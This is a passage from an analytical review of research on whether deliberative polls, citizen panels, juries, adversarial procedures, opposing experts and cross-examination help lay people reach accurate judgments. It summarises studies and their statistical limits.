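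Sanders counted 72 statistical tests across the last four explanations. Four gave significant results, one of them in the wrong direction, and chance alone would produce three or four. Sanders also tried the final quiz score, the measure that Luskin and colleagues prefer, and got almost the same results, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

These results don't rule out all five explanations. Sanders relied on participants' own ratings of the discussions because the project had money to analyse transcripts from only seven of the 25 groups. A group may rate a pleasant conversation highly even if nobody made a good argument. A six-question quiz could also miss most of what people learned in three days.

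Sanders suggests that the organizers may have unintentionally influenced participants. Academics with liberal views generally run these events, and their outlook may affect the atmosphere however neutral they try to be. Europolis participants also became more favourable to the European Union itself, which was not one of the two topics, but an earlier Europe-wide poll on whether Turkey should join did not have this effect. Sanders proposes testing the idea by running otherwise identical events with a different atmosphere. If the idea is right, balanced briefings and panels are not enough to make a procedure neutral.

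### Who persuaded whom?

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, examined what participants said to one another in a deliberative poll, which neither Luskin and colleagues nor Sanders did. The poll was American and was held online in January 2004. In five one-hour sessions, 264 people in 15 groups discussed national issues, such as the Iraq war and free trade, over a voice-only connection. Software and human coders identified 2,332 statements about the issues, worked out whether each one addressed a particular person or the whole group, and rated how well the speaker had justified it.

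People gave some justification in 89 percent of the statements they addressed to a specific person, compared with 69 percent of those they addressed to the group. Each justified statement that a participant received from someone with more liberal views on the issue predicted a move of 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative members had a smaller effect, of up to 0.1 points, on three of the four issues tested. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion.

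Westwood concludes that well-justified arguments between peers cause most of the change in opinion, but counted any statement with some justification, however poor, as well-justified. Westwood found no significant difference between the effects of weak and strong justifications, although there were too few examples to be sure. The results therefore suggest that people move towards the views of someone who addresses them with a reason, but not that better reasons move them further.

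Who addressed whom was not randomly assigned either, and some of the pattern could arise without any persuasion. Suppose a woman with moderate views gives a more conservative answer than usual in the first survey. Most of her group will then count as more liberal than she is, and so will most of the statements she receives. If she gives her usual answer in the second survey, she will seem to have responded to liberal arguments. Westwood adjusted for how far each person stood from the rest of the group, but not for whether they were to its left or right.

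People can change their minds because they have learned something. In Manchester, speakers who defended the rights of suspects asked people to imagine being wrongly accused. A listener could find this a good reason to change their mind without being able to answer any more quiz questions. Luskin and colleagues count such new perspectives as learning but could not measure them. For accuracy, it matters more whether sound arguments changed more minds than unsound ones, and none of the three studies tested that.

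### What could "better" mean without an answer key?

There is no correct answer to how harshly a country should punish burglars, so nobody can score participants' policy views for accuracy. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the aim of deliberation as bringing people closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. That is a standard in theory, but nobody can observe those views, so researchers use indirect signs of improvement. The most common is greater knowledge, although a better-informed person can still weigh the facts badly.

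Another sign is consistency in what majorities prefer. Suppose a third of the voters rank local control of taxes first, voluntary sharing second and compulsory sharing third. Another third prefer voluntary, then compulsory, then local. The rest prefer compulsory, then local, then voluntary. Two-thirds then prefer local control to voluntary sharing, two-thirds prefer voluntary to compulsory, and two-thirds prefer compulsory to local control, so whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another.

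This can't happen if everyone places the options along the same line, from no sharing to compulsory sharing, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. Farrar and colleagues therefore measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On revenue sharing, it rose from 52 to 80 percent over the New Haven event. In the groups that discussed the topic first, it had already risen from 47 to 78 percent by the second survey, compared with 56 to 63 percent in the other groups. A majority vote means more when people understand the options in the same way, but people who share that understanding can still choose the worst option.

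A third approach examines why opinions changed. Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, argues that a change of opinion is an improvement only if it comes about in the right way. If discussion works as its supporters hope, for example, dislike of a racial group should affect people's views on affirmative action less after it than before. Neblo compared people's opinions before and after discussions of affirmative action, gay people in the military and a flat tax, and reports substantial but qualified support for several predictions of this kind. Removing a prejudice should usually help people judge better, but it doesn't show that they reached the right answer. Groups can also go wrong in other ways, such as drifting to extremes or deferring to dominant members.

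Policy views also rest on factual beliefs. In the Manchester survey, agreement that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. Participants also became much less likely to choose reducing unemployment and poverty as one of the best ways to cut crime. The average rating fell from 3.10 to 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 4, one of the largest changes in the survey. Luskin and colleagues recall that many discussions included stories of well-off people who commit crimes and poor people who don't. Such stories are weak evidence, because poverty could greatly increase crime even if most poor people never broke the law. Researchers could have compared these beliefs with the best evidence on reoffending and unemployment to see whether they became more accurate over the weekend.

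### Citizens who write for other voters

A Citizens' Initiative Review comes closer to testing accuracy, because its participants have to produce factual claims. *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2021) describes the process. Between 20 and 24 citizens spend four or five days on a measure soon to go to a public vote. They hear from advocates on both sides and from other experts, and discuss the evidence in moderated groups. Then they write a short statement for voters, with the most important facts and the best arguments for and against the measure. Oregon introduced the reviews in 2010 and prints the statement in its official voters' pamphlet.

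Panel members who thought their review had been rigorous and fair were also more likely to think they had learned enough to decide well. This is weak evidence that they had learned enough because, as Knobloch and Gastil point out, members of a group may be poor judges of its analysis when they don't know what information is missing.

Experiments with the statements' readers provide more objective evidence. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, combined surveys from 13 reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018. A minipublic is a small group of randomly selected citizens, such as a review panel, who study an issue. The 10,872 respondents were registered voters who had not served on the panels and had not yet voted. The researchers randomly chose some to read the panel's statement, while the others read the official voter guide or nothing. All respondents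 then judged whether factual claims about the ballot measure were true or false. Scores ran from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

Readers of the statement gave more accurate answers, but some groups gained slightly less than others. The share of answers that were both confident and correct was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers among white voters, and 7 points higher among Hispanic voters. Asian and Black voters also gained less than white voters. Households earning $40,000 to $80,000 gained more than poorer ones and most richer ones. Gains did not differ significantly by education, sex, age or interest in politics.

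Ársælsson and Gastil could not explain the ethnic gap. Asian, Black and Hispanic voters had somewhat less faith in public deliberation, but adjusting for this did not shrink the gap. The groups had also started with similar knowledge. The researchers suggest that minority voters may have doubted that a mostly white panel would represent their concerns, but they had no data to test this.

Since the researchers chose the readers at random, the statements almost certainly caused the gains. But the quiz questions came from claims in the statements, so a voter could do well just by believing what the panel had written. The quiz could not show whether the panel had left out an important fact, and it was a poor test of how well the panel had judged the evidence. Independent experts could test that by checking the claims advocates made during a review, including those the panel rejected, to see whether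 the panel had kept the true claims and discarded the false ones.

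## How often do real juries reach the right verdict?

Jurors also have to decide what is true after hearing two opposed sides, but there is rarely a way to check their verdict. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, including some in death penalty cases. But Spencer notes that cases with a known answer are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary trials go wrong.

Many verdicts also depend on more than facts. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that a statement about a car's speed is true or false in a fairly simple sense, but deciding whether the driver was careless requires applying a legal standard. In a manslaughter trial after a fatal crash, two sensible juries could agree about the speed and disagree about whether the driver was careless. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, observes that many cases have no single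 correct verdict, even when scientists testify. For example, some juries have found that the weed killer Roundup caused a plaintiff's cancer, and others have found for the manufacturer. A judge who presided over one of these trials wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides.

Researchers usually compare verdicts with the trial judge's opinion, but in studies of medical malpractice they have used the opinions of physicians who reviewed the patient's care.

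### Agreement with the trial judge

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided the criminal cases that juries heard in their courts. They published the results from 3,576 trials in *The American Jury* (1966). *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Like both studies, the table counts each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

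| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The rate of agreement hardly changed in almost 50 years. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel also found 78 percent agreement in civil trials, according to Hans, but the disagreements in those trials did not favour either side much.

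Agreement between judges and juries varied widely by city, from 88 percent in Los Angeles and 89 percent in Phoenix to 66 percent in the Bronx and 64 percent in Washington. Juries in Phoenix were slightly harsher than the judges, though this could have been chance. The variation between cities may reflect differences in the cases rather than in the quality of the juries, because prosecutors and defence lawyers in each city decide which cases to settle by plea bargain, and the cases left for trial may be harder in one place than another.

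Much of the nearly 80 percent agreement could also arise by chance, because most trials end in conviction. A judge and jury who convicted at the observed rates but ignored the evidence would still agree 62 percent of the time. Spencer puts the actual agreement rates, excluding hung juries, at 80 percent for the older study and 77 percent for the newer one, both less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

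Most disagreements arose when the evidence was close. In part of the 1950s data, judge and jury agreed in 91 percent of the cases the judge called clear and 60 percent of those the judge called close. Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries demanded stronger proof than judges did. They also suggested that close evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law (described in Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). Under either explanation, the jury would have understood the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues likewise found little sign that complicated evidence or law caused the disagreements, and they favour the explanation that juries have a higher threshold for conviction.

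Jurors, however, report a lower threshold for conviction than judges do. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a study that asked 106 judges and 25 jurors what probability of guilt amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges said 89 percent and the jurors said 79 percent. If jurors applied these thresholds, they would convict more often than judges rather than less often, so the stated numbers are probably a poor guide to how juries decide.

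The newer study also asked judges to rate the strength of the evidence for conviction.

| Judge's rating of the evidence | Trials | Jury convicted | Judge would have convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26 | 46% | 27% |
| Medium | 149 | 61% | 78% |
| Strong | 113 | 87% | 99% |

Juries convicted more often when the judge thought the evidence was stronger, which suggests they were responding to the evidence. The relationship looks much closer when jurors rate the evidence themselves. They convicted in 17 percent of the cases they considered weak and 98 percent of those they considered strong. But this comparison is partly circular, because jurors who have just convicted someone are likely to describe the evidence as strong. Judge and jury placed the evidence in the same one of the three categories in only 56 percent of cases.

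### From agreement to accuracy

A judge and jury who err independently and are each right 88 percent of the time would agree in about 79 percent of cases. But so would a jury that is right 80 percent of the time and a judge who is right 98 percent of the time, since 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 is about 0.79.

Shared errors make the agreement rate even harder to interpret. Suppose a convincing liar deceives both judge and jury in one trial out of ten, and in the other nine they are equally accurate and err independently. If they agreed in 79 percent of all trials, each would have been right in only about 78 percent.

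Spencer dealt with this uncertainty by calculating a ceiling. He assumed that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries, and that their errors are either independent or tend to coincide. If they agree in a share *a* of cases, the jury's accuracy can then be no higher than

½ × (1 + √(2*a* − 1)).

This gives an estimated jury accuracy of 89 percent for the 1950s trials and 87 percent for the newer ones. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the jury estimates fall to 84 and 82 percent.

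The ceiling depends on the assumption that judges are at least as accurate as juries. This is plausible, because judges know the law better and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not. But Hans points out that judges may understand scientific evidence no better than jurors do, and cites a finding that only about 7 percent of federal judges studied science or technology at college. A jury may also notice things that a single judge misses. If juries were 10 points more accurate than judges, the newer ceiling would be 92 percent.

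To estimate how often juries make each kind of mistake, Spencer used 271 of the newer trials in which both the judge and the jurors had rated the evidence. Each trial had two verdicts and two ratings, but no record of whether the defendant was truly guilty. He included true guilt in his model as an unknown and looked for the error rates that best reproduced how often each combination of verdicts and ratings occurred. For 1,000 defendants, his preferred estimates give the following results.

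| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 619 | 706 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 101 | 14 |
| Not guilty and acquitted | 210 | 176 |
| Not guilty but convicted | 70 | 104 |
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 88% |

A court that convicted everyone would be right 72 percent of the time, so the jury's 83 percent is a fairly modest improvement. The judge's lead over the jury depends on how many defendants are guilty. Judges reached the right verdict for 98 percent of the guilty defendants and 63 percent of the others, compared with 86 and 75 percent for juries. If half the defendants had been guilty, judge and jury would have been equally accurate, at about 80 percent.

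The estimates also imply that juries convicted a quarter of the defendants who were not guilty, and that one conviction in ten was wrong. These figures are imprecise, with a standard error of 7 percentage points on the first. Juries appeared better than judges at avoiding wrongful convictions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that juries acquit more guilty people than judges would.

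A larger problem is that the model uses only the opinions of people who attended the trial. If a lying witness convinces everyone that an innocent defendant is guilty, the model will probably count both the judge's and the jury's verdicts as correct. If the evidence against a guilty defendant is so thin that judge and jury both acquit, the model may count the defendant as not guilty. The trials were also not a representative sample, and Spencer calls the estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

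### Malpractice verdicts and medical reviewers

Malpractice trials allow a comparison with people who did not sit through the trial. In several studies, physicians reviewed the care a patient had received and rated the evidence that the doctor had been negligent. The law professor Philip Peters brought together three decades of jury research in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* gives the main results:

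| Reviewers' rating of the evidence of negligence | Trials won by the patient |
|---|---|
| Weak | 10–20% |
| Unclear | 20–30% |
| Strong | 50% |

Verdicts loosely follow the reviewers' ratings. The discrepancies mostly favour doctors, contrary to what many physicians believe. Doctors win nearly all the cases that reviewers think they should win and about half of those that reviewers think they should lose. Peters also found that defendants and their hired experts were better than patients and their experts at persuading juries to disagree with the reviewers.

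This suggests that the side with better advocates can win an adversarial argument even when the evidence is against it. In a second 2007 article, *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, Peters lists several advantages that defendants have in negotiations, including more experienced lawyers and easier access to information and expert witnesses. These could plausibly help them in front of a jury too.

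However, the reviewers can be wrong too. Peters cites research in which physicians disagreed about a diagnosis 23 to 34 percent of the time, and reports similar disagreement when they rate one another's work. Physicians are also reluctant to call a colleague negligent. When physicians read about cases that a senior panel had already judged clearly negligent, only 30 percent said the patient should receive compensation. Some patients who won with "weak" evidence may therefore have deserved to. The same reluctance makes patients' losses in "strong" cases harder to excuse, because reviewers presumably needed a lot of evidence to give that rating.

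### Which claims reach a jury?

Most strong claims never go to trial. Peters reports that insurers pay a settlement in 85 to 90 percent of claims with strong evidence, 40 to 65 percent of uncertain ones and 10 to 20 percent of weak ones. Juries therefore see only the few strong claims that the insurer chose to contest, and these may differ from the strong claims that settled.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers rate 100 claims as strong and are right about 90 of them. The insurer, which has interviews and sworn statements the reviewers never saw, settles 85 of the 90 sound claims and 2 of the 10 unsound ones. That leaves 13 claims for trial, 5 of them sound. A jury that made no mistakes would find for the patient in 5 of the 13, or 38 percent, below the 50 percent in the real data.

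Selection could also work the other way. An insurer might fight a sound claim because the patient would make a poor witness or because its own expert is unusually persuasive. In that case, many of the patients' losses in strong cases would be real errors by the jury. Win rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

Some factual errors also follow by design from the burden of proof. A patient must show that negligence was more likely than not, so the doctor should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. If half the patients in such cases had in fact been treated negligently, a jury that followed the law perfectly would get the facts wrong half the time. Its verdicts would still be right on what Spencer calls the procedural view. The low win rate for patients in unclear cases is therefore roughly what we should expect from juries that follow the law.

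In criminal trials the burden of proof is much heavier. If 100 defendants are each 80 percent likely to be guilty on the evidence, a jury that requires 90 percent certainty will acquit them all, freeing about 80 guilty people to protect about 20 innocent ones. Some of the wrongful acquittals in Spencer's estimates are presumably of this kind. But the burden of proof can't explain the wrongful convictions, and in civil cases it is too light to explain why doctors win half the trials in which the evidence against them is strong.

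### Adversarial and inquisitorial presentation

All these juries heard both sides, so the studies can't show whether doing so made them more accurate. Nobody has had the same real juries decide the same cases after hearing only one side or a neutral expert. Researchers have had to test such differences in the laboratory, usually by comparing the adversarial procedure of American and English courts with the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe.

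Damaska describes how inquisitorial and adversarial trials differ. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge reads the case file beforehand, asks witnesses to tell their story and then questions them, leaving the parties only a few questions at the end. In an adversarial trial, the parties do most of the questioning, and the jury hears the facts as two alternating one-sided accounts.

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran one of the first experiments on adversarial presentation in 1972. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, report that either two opposing people or a single person presented the facts of a case, and that decision makers' pre-trial biases affected their decisions less when two people presented. This is encouraging evidence for the adversarial method, but the single presenter only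 partly imitated an inquisitorial trial, in which the decision maker asks the questions. Reducing the influence of prior beliefs also improves accuracy only if those beliefs are misleading.

The same three researchers then studied what lawyers pass on to the court. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 law students investigated a stabbing by buying facts and then chose which ones to give the judge. Some had instructions to win for a client, and others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters arranged for 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts to favour the student's side.

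Students working for a client passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their case, while the other students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Students with a client searched harder only when the facts were against them. They bought an average of 27.5 facts when 25 percent of the facts were favourable and 17 when 75 percent were, if their opponent was also working for a client.

Together, these habits can make a weak case look stronger than it is. If each lawyer passed on every favourable fact and nothing else, the weaker side would supply about 7 facts and the stronger side about 13. The weaker side would then have 35 percent of the evidence the judge saw, compared with a true share of 25 percent. Equal effort would have preserved the true share. The extra searching could still be useful if it uncovered a decisive fact, but a judge who only compared the number of facts on each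 side would think the case closer than it was.

*The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that taking a side changes how lawyers interpret the evidence, so some may leave out damaging facts because they sincerely think those facts are unimportant.

Two later studies measured accuracy more directly. Guerra and colleagues describe an experiment by Block and others (2000) in which the party who deserved to lose held a damaging piece of information. In the adversarial procedure, the parties controlled what information was revealed, and the decision maker stayed passive until the end. In the inquisitorial procedure, the decision maker ran the investigation. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when the other party knew nothing about the hidden information, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue to what it was. This fits the disclosure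 models of Milgrom and Roberts, in which competition works only if someone with a reason to produce the evidence is able to do so.

Block and Parker (2004) found that inquisitorial decision makers were more accurate than adversarial ones when the decisive information never came out. The adversarial decision makers more often split the disputed money equally, even though one party deserved to win.

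In Guerra and colleagues' own experiment, careful defendants won more often under the inquisitorial procedure, but this doesn't show that the procedure is more accurate. The experimenters represented the inquisitorial judge by giving whichever party was in the right a head start, so they assumed the judge's accuracy instead of testing it. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that participants in experiments invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country uses. This doesn't show that adversarial procedures are more accurate either, because people can prefer a procedure for the control it gives them.

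## Do opposing experts and cross-examination help jurors recognize bad science?

In 1901, the American judge Learned Hand asked how a jury could decide between two experts when each spoke from "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the question because courts still ask jurors to choose between experts on subjects the jurors don't know enough about to decide alone.

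The US Supreme Court gave an optimistic answer in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, over the children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight well-qualified experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The lower courts refused to admit the families' evidence because scientists in the field did not generally accept its methods.

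The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer essential. Trial judges should instead decide whether the science was valid by asking, for example, whether anyone had tested the theory and how often the technique gave wrong answers. The company warned that juries would hear absurd pseudoscience and be unable to cope. The Court thought this too pessimistic, because "vigorous cross-examination, presentation of contrary evidence" and careful instructions on the burden of proof were the traditional ways to attack shaky evidence. The Court supported this prediction about how lay judges behave with an earlier case, not with any study of jurors.

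The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of the time since then testing that prediction, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. One early experiment suggested that flawed studies would often reach juries. Judges read about research that a psychologist planned to present in a sexual harassment case, in versions that were either sound or had a serious flaw, such as lacking a control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound ones. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a survey of state judges in which 91 percent approved of their role in screening evidence, but only 52 percent thought their education had prepared them for it.

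Screening by judges may even make jurors less careful. Mock jurors have been less critical of a study when it was presented in a trial than when they read about it elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed that a court would admit only valid evidence. If so, judges are relying on jurors to catch flawed studies that jurors assume have already been screened out.

### Better judgment or less trust?

The Court's prediction amounts to sensitization, meaning that a challenge helps jurors tell a flawed study from a sound one. To test it, researchers such as Levett and Kovera vary both the quality of the study and the challenge to it.

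Suppose 70 percent of jurors believe an unchallenged expert, whether the expert's study is sound or flawed. The table uses invented numbers to show how a challenge might then produce sensitization or general skepticism.

| Jurors who still believe the expert (invented numbers) | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitization | 65% | 35% |
| General skepticism | 50% | 50% |

The challenge lowers average trust to 50 percent in both rows, but jurors become better at telling sound studies from flawed ones only in the first. Suppose half the studies are sound, and jurors are right when they believe a sound study or reject a flawed one. Without a challenge, they are right 50 percent of the time. Sensitization raises this to 65 percent, and general skepticism leaves it at 50.

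General skepticism does change accuracy when sound and unsound studies are not equally common. If 80 percent of the studies are sound, skepticism lowers accuracy from 62 to 50 percent. If only 20 percent are sound, it raises accuracy from 38 to 50 percent. So general skepticism helps only if most of the expert evidence in court is unsound.

Levett and Kovera found that jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert to oppose the defence's. The increase did not depend on whether the defence expert's study was sound or whether the opposing expert criticized its methods. Jurors seem to have become generally skeptical because the experts disagreed, regardless of the reasons for the disagreement.

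In later work, Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert made jurors doubt whether scientists generally accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts. Koehler's readers made a similar mistake when comments from two disagreeing experts hid a consensus. The response is somewhat reasonable, because experts do disagree more often on unsettled questions. But a trial, like a staged debate, can have an expert on each side even when nearly all experts in the field agree.

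### A large effect that is hard to interpret

Opposing experts can change verdicts. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial. In most versions, a prosecution expert testified about fingerprints, and in some of these a defence expert replied. In one type of reply, the defence expert explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong. In the other two, the defence expert had examined the prints and found them either too poor to compare or not the defendant's. CSAFE, the forensic research centre that funded the study, summarizes the results in *Battling to a Draw* (2025).

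| Evidence | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Reply: the method can go wrong | 58% |
| Reply: the prints are too poor to compare | 38% |
| Reply: the prints are not the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert added 52 percentage points to the conviction rate. Explaining the weaknesses of the method removed about a third of that increase, and a flat contradiction removed about 85 percent. Jurors had some reason to respond more to the contradiction, since it was about the prints in this case rather than fingerprints in general. But if they had fully believed that the prints belonged to someone else, they should probably have convicted less often than jurors who heard nothing about fingerprints. Instead, the two experts' testimony nearly cancelled out, much as two strong opposing frames did in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

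Mitchell and Garrett did not vary the quality of the prosecution's evidence, so their results can't show whether jurors got better at spotting a doubtful match or would have dismissed a good one just as readily. A guilty defendant can also hire an expert to dispute a correct match. If that expert's testimony cut convictions from 76 to 32 percent, it would make the verdicts less accurate.

For *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*, Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025) asked 114 people how certain they were about an expert's conclusions on whether ammunition came from a particular gun. People were less certain after a cross-examination that cited criticism of the discipline, and they remained less certain after the other lawyer replied that courts routinely admit such evidence. The lower certainty may have been warranted, since the National Academy of Sciences is among the discipline's critics.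 But the experiment varied only how confidently the expert spoke, not how good the underlying comparison was, and it didn't test whether people would have resisted an equally forceful attack on a sound method.

### Which flaws can jurors see?

Kovera and her colleagues have varied the quality of the science in several experiments, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Challenge | Flaw in the science | Did jurors distinguish better? |
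|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera and others (1999) | Cross-examination | A measure that did not capture what it was meant to | No |
| Levett and Kovera (2008) | Opposing expert | Poor methods | No, they trusted all the testimony less |
| Austin and Kovera (2015) | Scientifically informed cross-examination | No control group | Yes |
| Jones and Kovera (2015) | Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Flaws that undermined the study's conclusions | Yes |
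| Chorn and Kovera (2019) | Scientifically informed cross-examination | An unreliable test, or a tester who knew what result to expect | No |

In the 2019 study, 192 mock jurors each read one of several versions of a trial in which an expert had given an intelligence test. In one version, she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have influenced the scores. She admitted under cross-examination that this could make the test invalid. Even so, the cross-examination did not help jurors distinguish that version from one in which she had tested all the children without knowing what to expect. Palo Alto University quotes Chorn and Kovera as finding it "unclear what else could be incorporated" into a cross-examination to help jurors.

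Part of this failure may have simpler explanations. In the version with the less reliable test, the expert called its reliability average, and the better test's excellent. "Average" doesn't sound like a reason to reject a test, so jurors may not have realized the test had a serious weakness. The experiment also had at least six combinations of test quality and cross-examination, which left about 32 people or fewer in each, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

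A missing control group is easier to explain to jurors than an unreliable test. Suppose an expert testifies that 90 of 100 people who took a cold remedy recovered within a week. A lawyer only has to ask how many would have recovered without it. Jurors know that colds go away, so they can see the problem once they hear the question. To judge whether a test is reliable enough, they would need to know how consistent good tests usually are, which people don't learn from everyday life.

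Some jurors can almost spot a missing control group without help. Studies disagree about how well they do, but Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that people who enjoy thinking hard understand the problem better than people who don't. Cross-examination may therefore work best on flaws that jurors already partly understand. This fits Boudreau and McCubbins's mathematics experiments, in which giving judges reasons raised their earnings on easy problems but not on hard ones. In Goldman's terms, a good question turns an esoteric point into one that the novice can check.

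The visual demonstration may have helped in a similar way. Jones and Kovera's opposing expert took jurors through the flaws in the study and showed how each one undermined the conclusion. A juror who can follow each step has less need to take the critic's word that the study is flawed. In a recent case, Kovera persuaded a judge to allow slides on how much depends on the share of suspects in police line-ups who are guilty, a point most people find difficult.

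A made-up example shows why slides might help. Suppose witnesses pick out the suspect in 60 percent of line-ups when the suspect is guilty and 10 percent when the suspect is innocent. If 80 of 100 suspects are guilty, witnesses will pick out 48 guilty people and 2 innocent ones, so 4 percent of the identifications are wrong. If only 20 are guilty, witnesses will pick out 12 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so 40 percent are wrong, even though the witnesses are just as good. Many people would struggle to follow this if they heard it once, but could easily check it on a screen.

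This explanation is plausible but rests on few experiments, and those experiments differ in more than the type of flaw. Nobody seems to have tested the same jurors on both an easy flaw and a hard one, with an equally clear challenge to each. With so few studies, some of the successes and failures could also be due to chance.

### When only the weak study comes under attack

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested cross-examination in a case with two experts. They played 192 students a recorded trial in which a man claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his colon cancer. One expert had found a link between PCBs and cancer in rats, and the other had found none. One study was strong, with a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. Half the students heard the strong study from the plaintiff's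 expert and half from the defendant company's. Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the strong study.

In every version, the lawyers questioned both experts about their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the students also heard a cross-examination about the flaws in the weak study. The table shows the students' average ratings before they discussed the case.

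| | Questions about the experts only | Also questions about the weak study |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the accurate verdict (1 to 22) | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Credibility of the strong expert (1 to 6) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Credibility of the weak expert (1 to 6) | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Salerno and colleagues report that questions about the weak study significantly improved verdicts overall, but the benefit appears small at first in these averages. Students who didn't hear the questions rated the weak expert slightly above the strong one. Those who did rated the two about equally, and clearly preferred the strong expert only after group discussion. The questions lowered trust in the weak expert more than in the strong one, so this looks like sensitization rather than general skepticism.

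Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a similar but much smaller experiment with 55 students. Cross-examination again affected jurors' judgments by changing how they rated the weaker expert, and it helped most among students less inclined to think hard about the evidence.

Salerno and colleagues' cross-examiner criticized the research only when it was flawed. The strong expert was asked about fees and qualifications, but not about the study's use of rats or the doses they received. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would attack the strong study too, perhaps by arguing that results in rats may not apply to people. Jurors would then have to tell serious criticisms from trivial ones, which is harder than noticing that only one study has been criticized.

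### Lawyers who miss the flaw

Real lawyers don't seem to aim their criticism as accurately as the experimenters did. Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same descriptions of sound and flawed research that the judges had read, and asked whether they would try to exclude the testimony. Ninety-five percent said they would, whatever the quality of the study. Most explained that they routinely try to exclude expert testimony that hurts their case.

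The lawyers' plans for cross-examination were no more selective. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the lawyers rarely mentioned problems with a study's design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. If 95 percent of lawyers object whether a study is sound or flawed, a judge or juror who hears a lawyer attack a study learns almost nothing about whether it is flawed.

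Lawyers did a little better in Chorn and Kovera's experiment. The 95 lawyers rated the reliable test above the unreliable one but did not notice the problem when the tester knew what result to expect. Even when they saw a difference in quality, it did not affect whether they would try to exclude the evidence.

The successful experiments may therefore overstate what cross-examination achieves in practice, because a researcher who knew exactly what was wrong wrote the questions. A juror who misses a flaw in a real trial may never have had a fair chance to see it. An opposing expert could make up for the lawyer's lack of training, and Kovera reports that experts do identify the flaws when a lawyer asks them to testify against a bad study. But the lawyer still has to realize that an expert is worth hiring for this purpose. Even then, unless the expert can show jurors the flaw, they may respond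 with the general skepticism that Levett and Kovera found.

### Judging the speaker instead of the science

Jurors who can't follow the evidence may judge the person presenting it instead. In a 1996 study by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, mock jurors heard two scientists disagree about whether PCBs had made someone ill. When one scientist used complex language, jurors found him more persuasive if he had impressive credentials. When he used simple language, they relied mainly on what he said, and his credentials made little difference.

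Credentials are a reasonable guide for jurors if better-qualified experts are right more often. But both parties in a trial can usually afford an expert with a doctorate, so credentials may do little to help jurors choose between them. Complex language could also favour the side with the weaker study, because it makes flaws harder to see.

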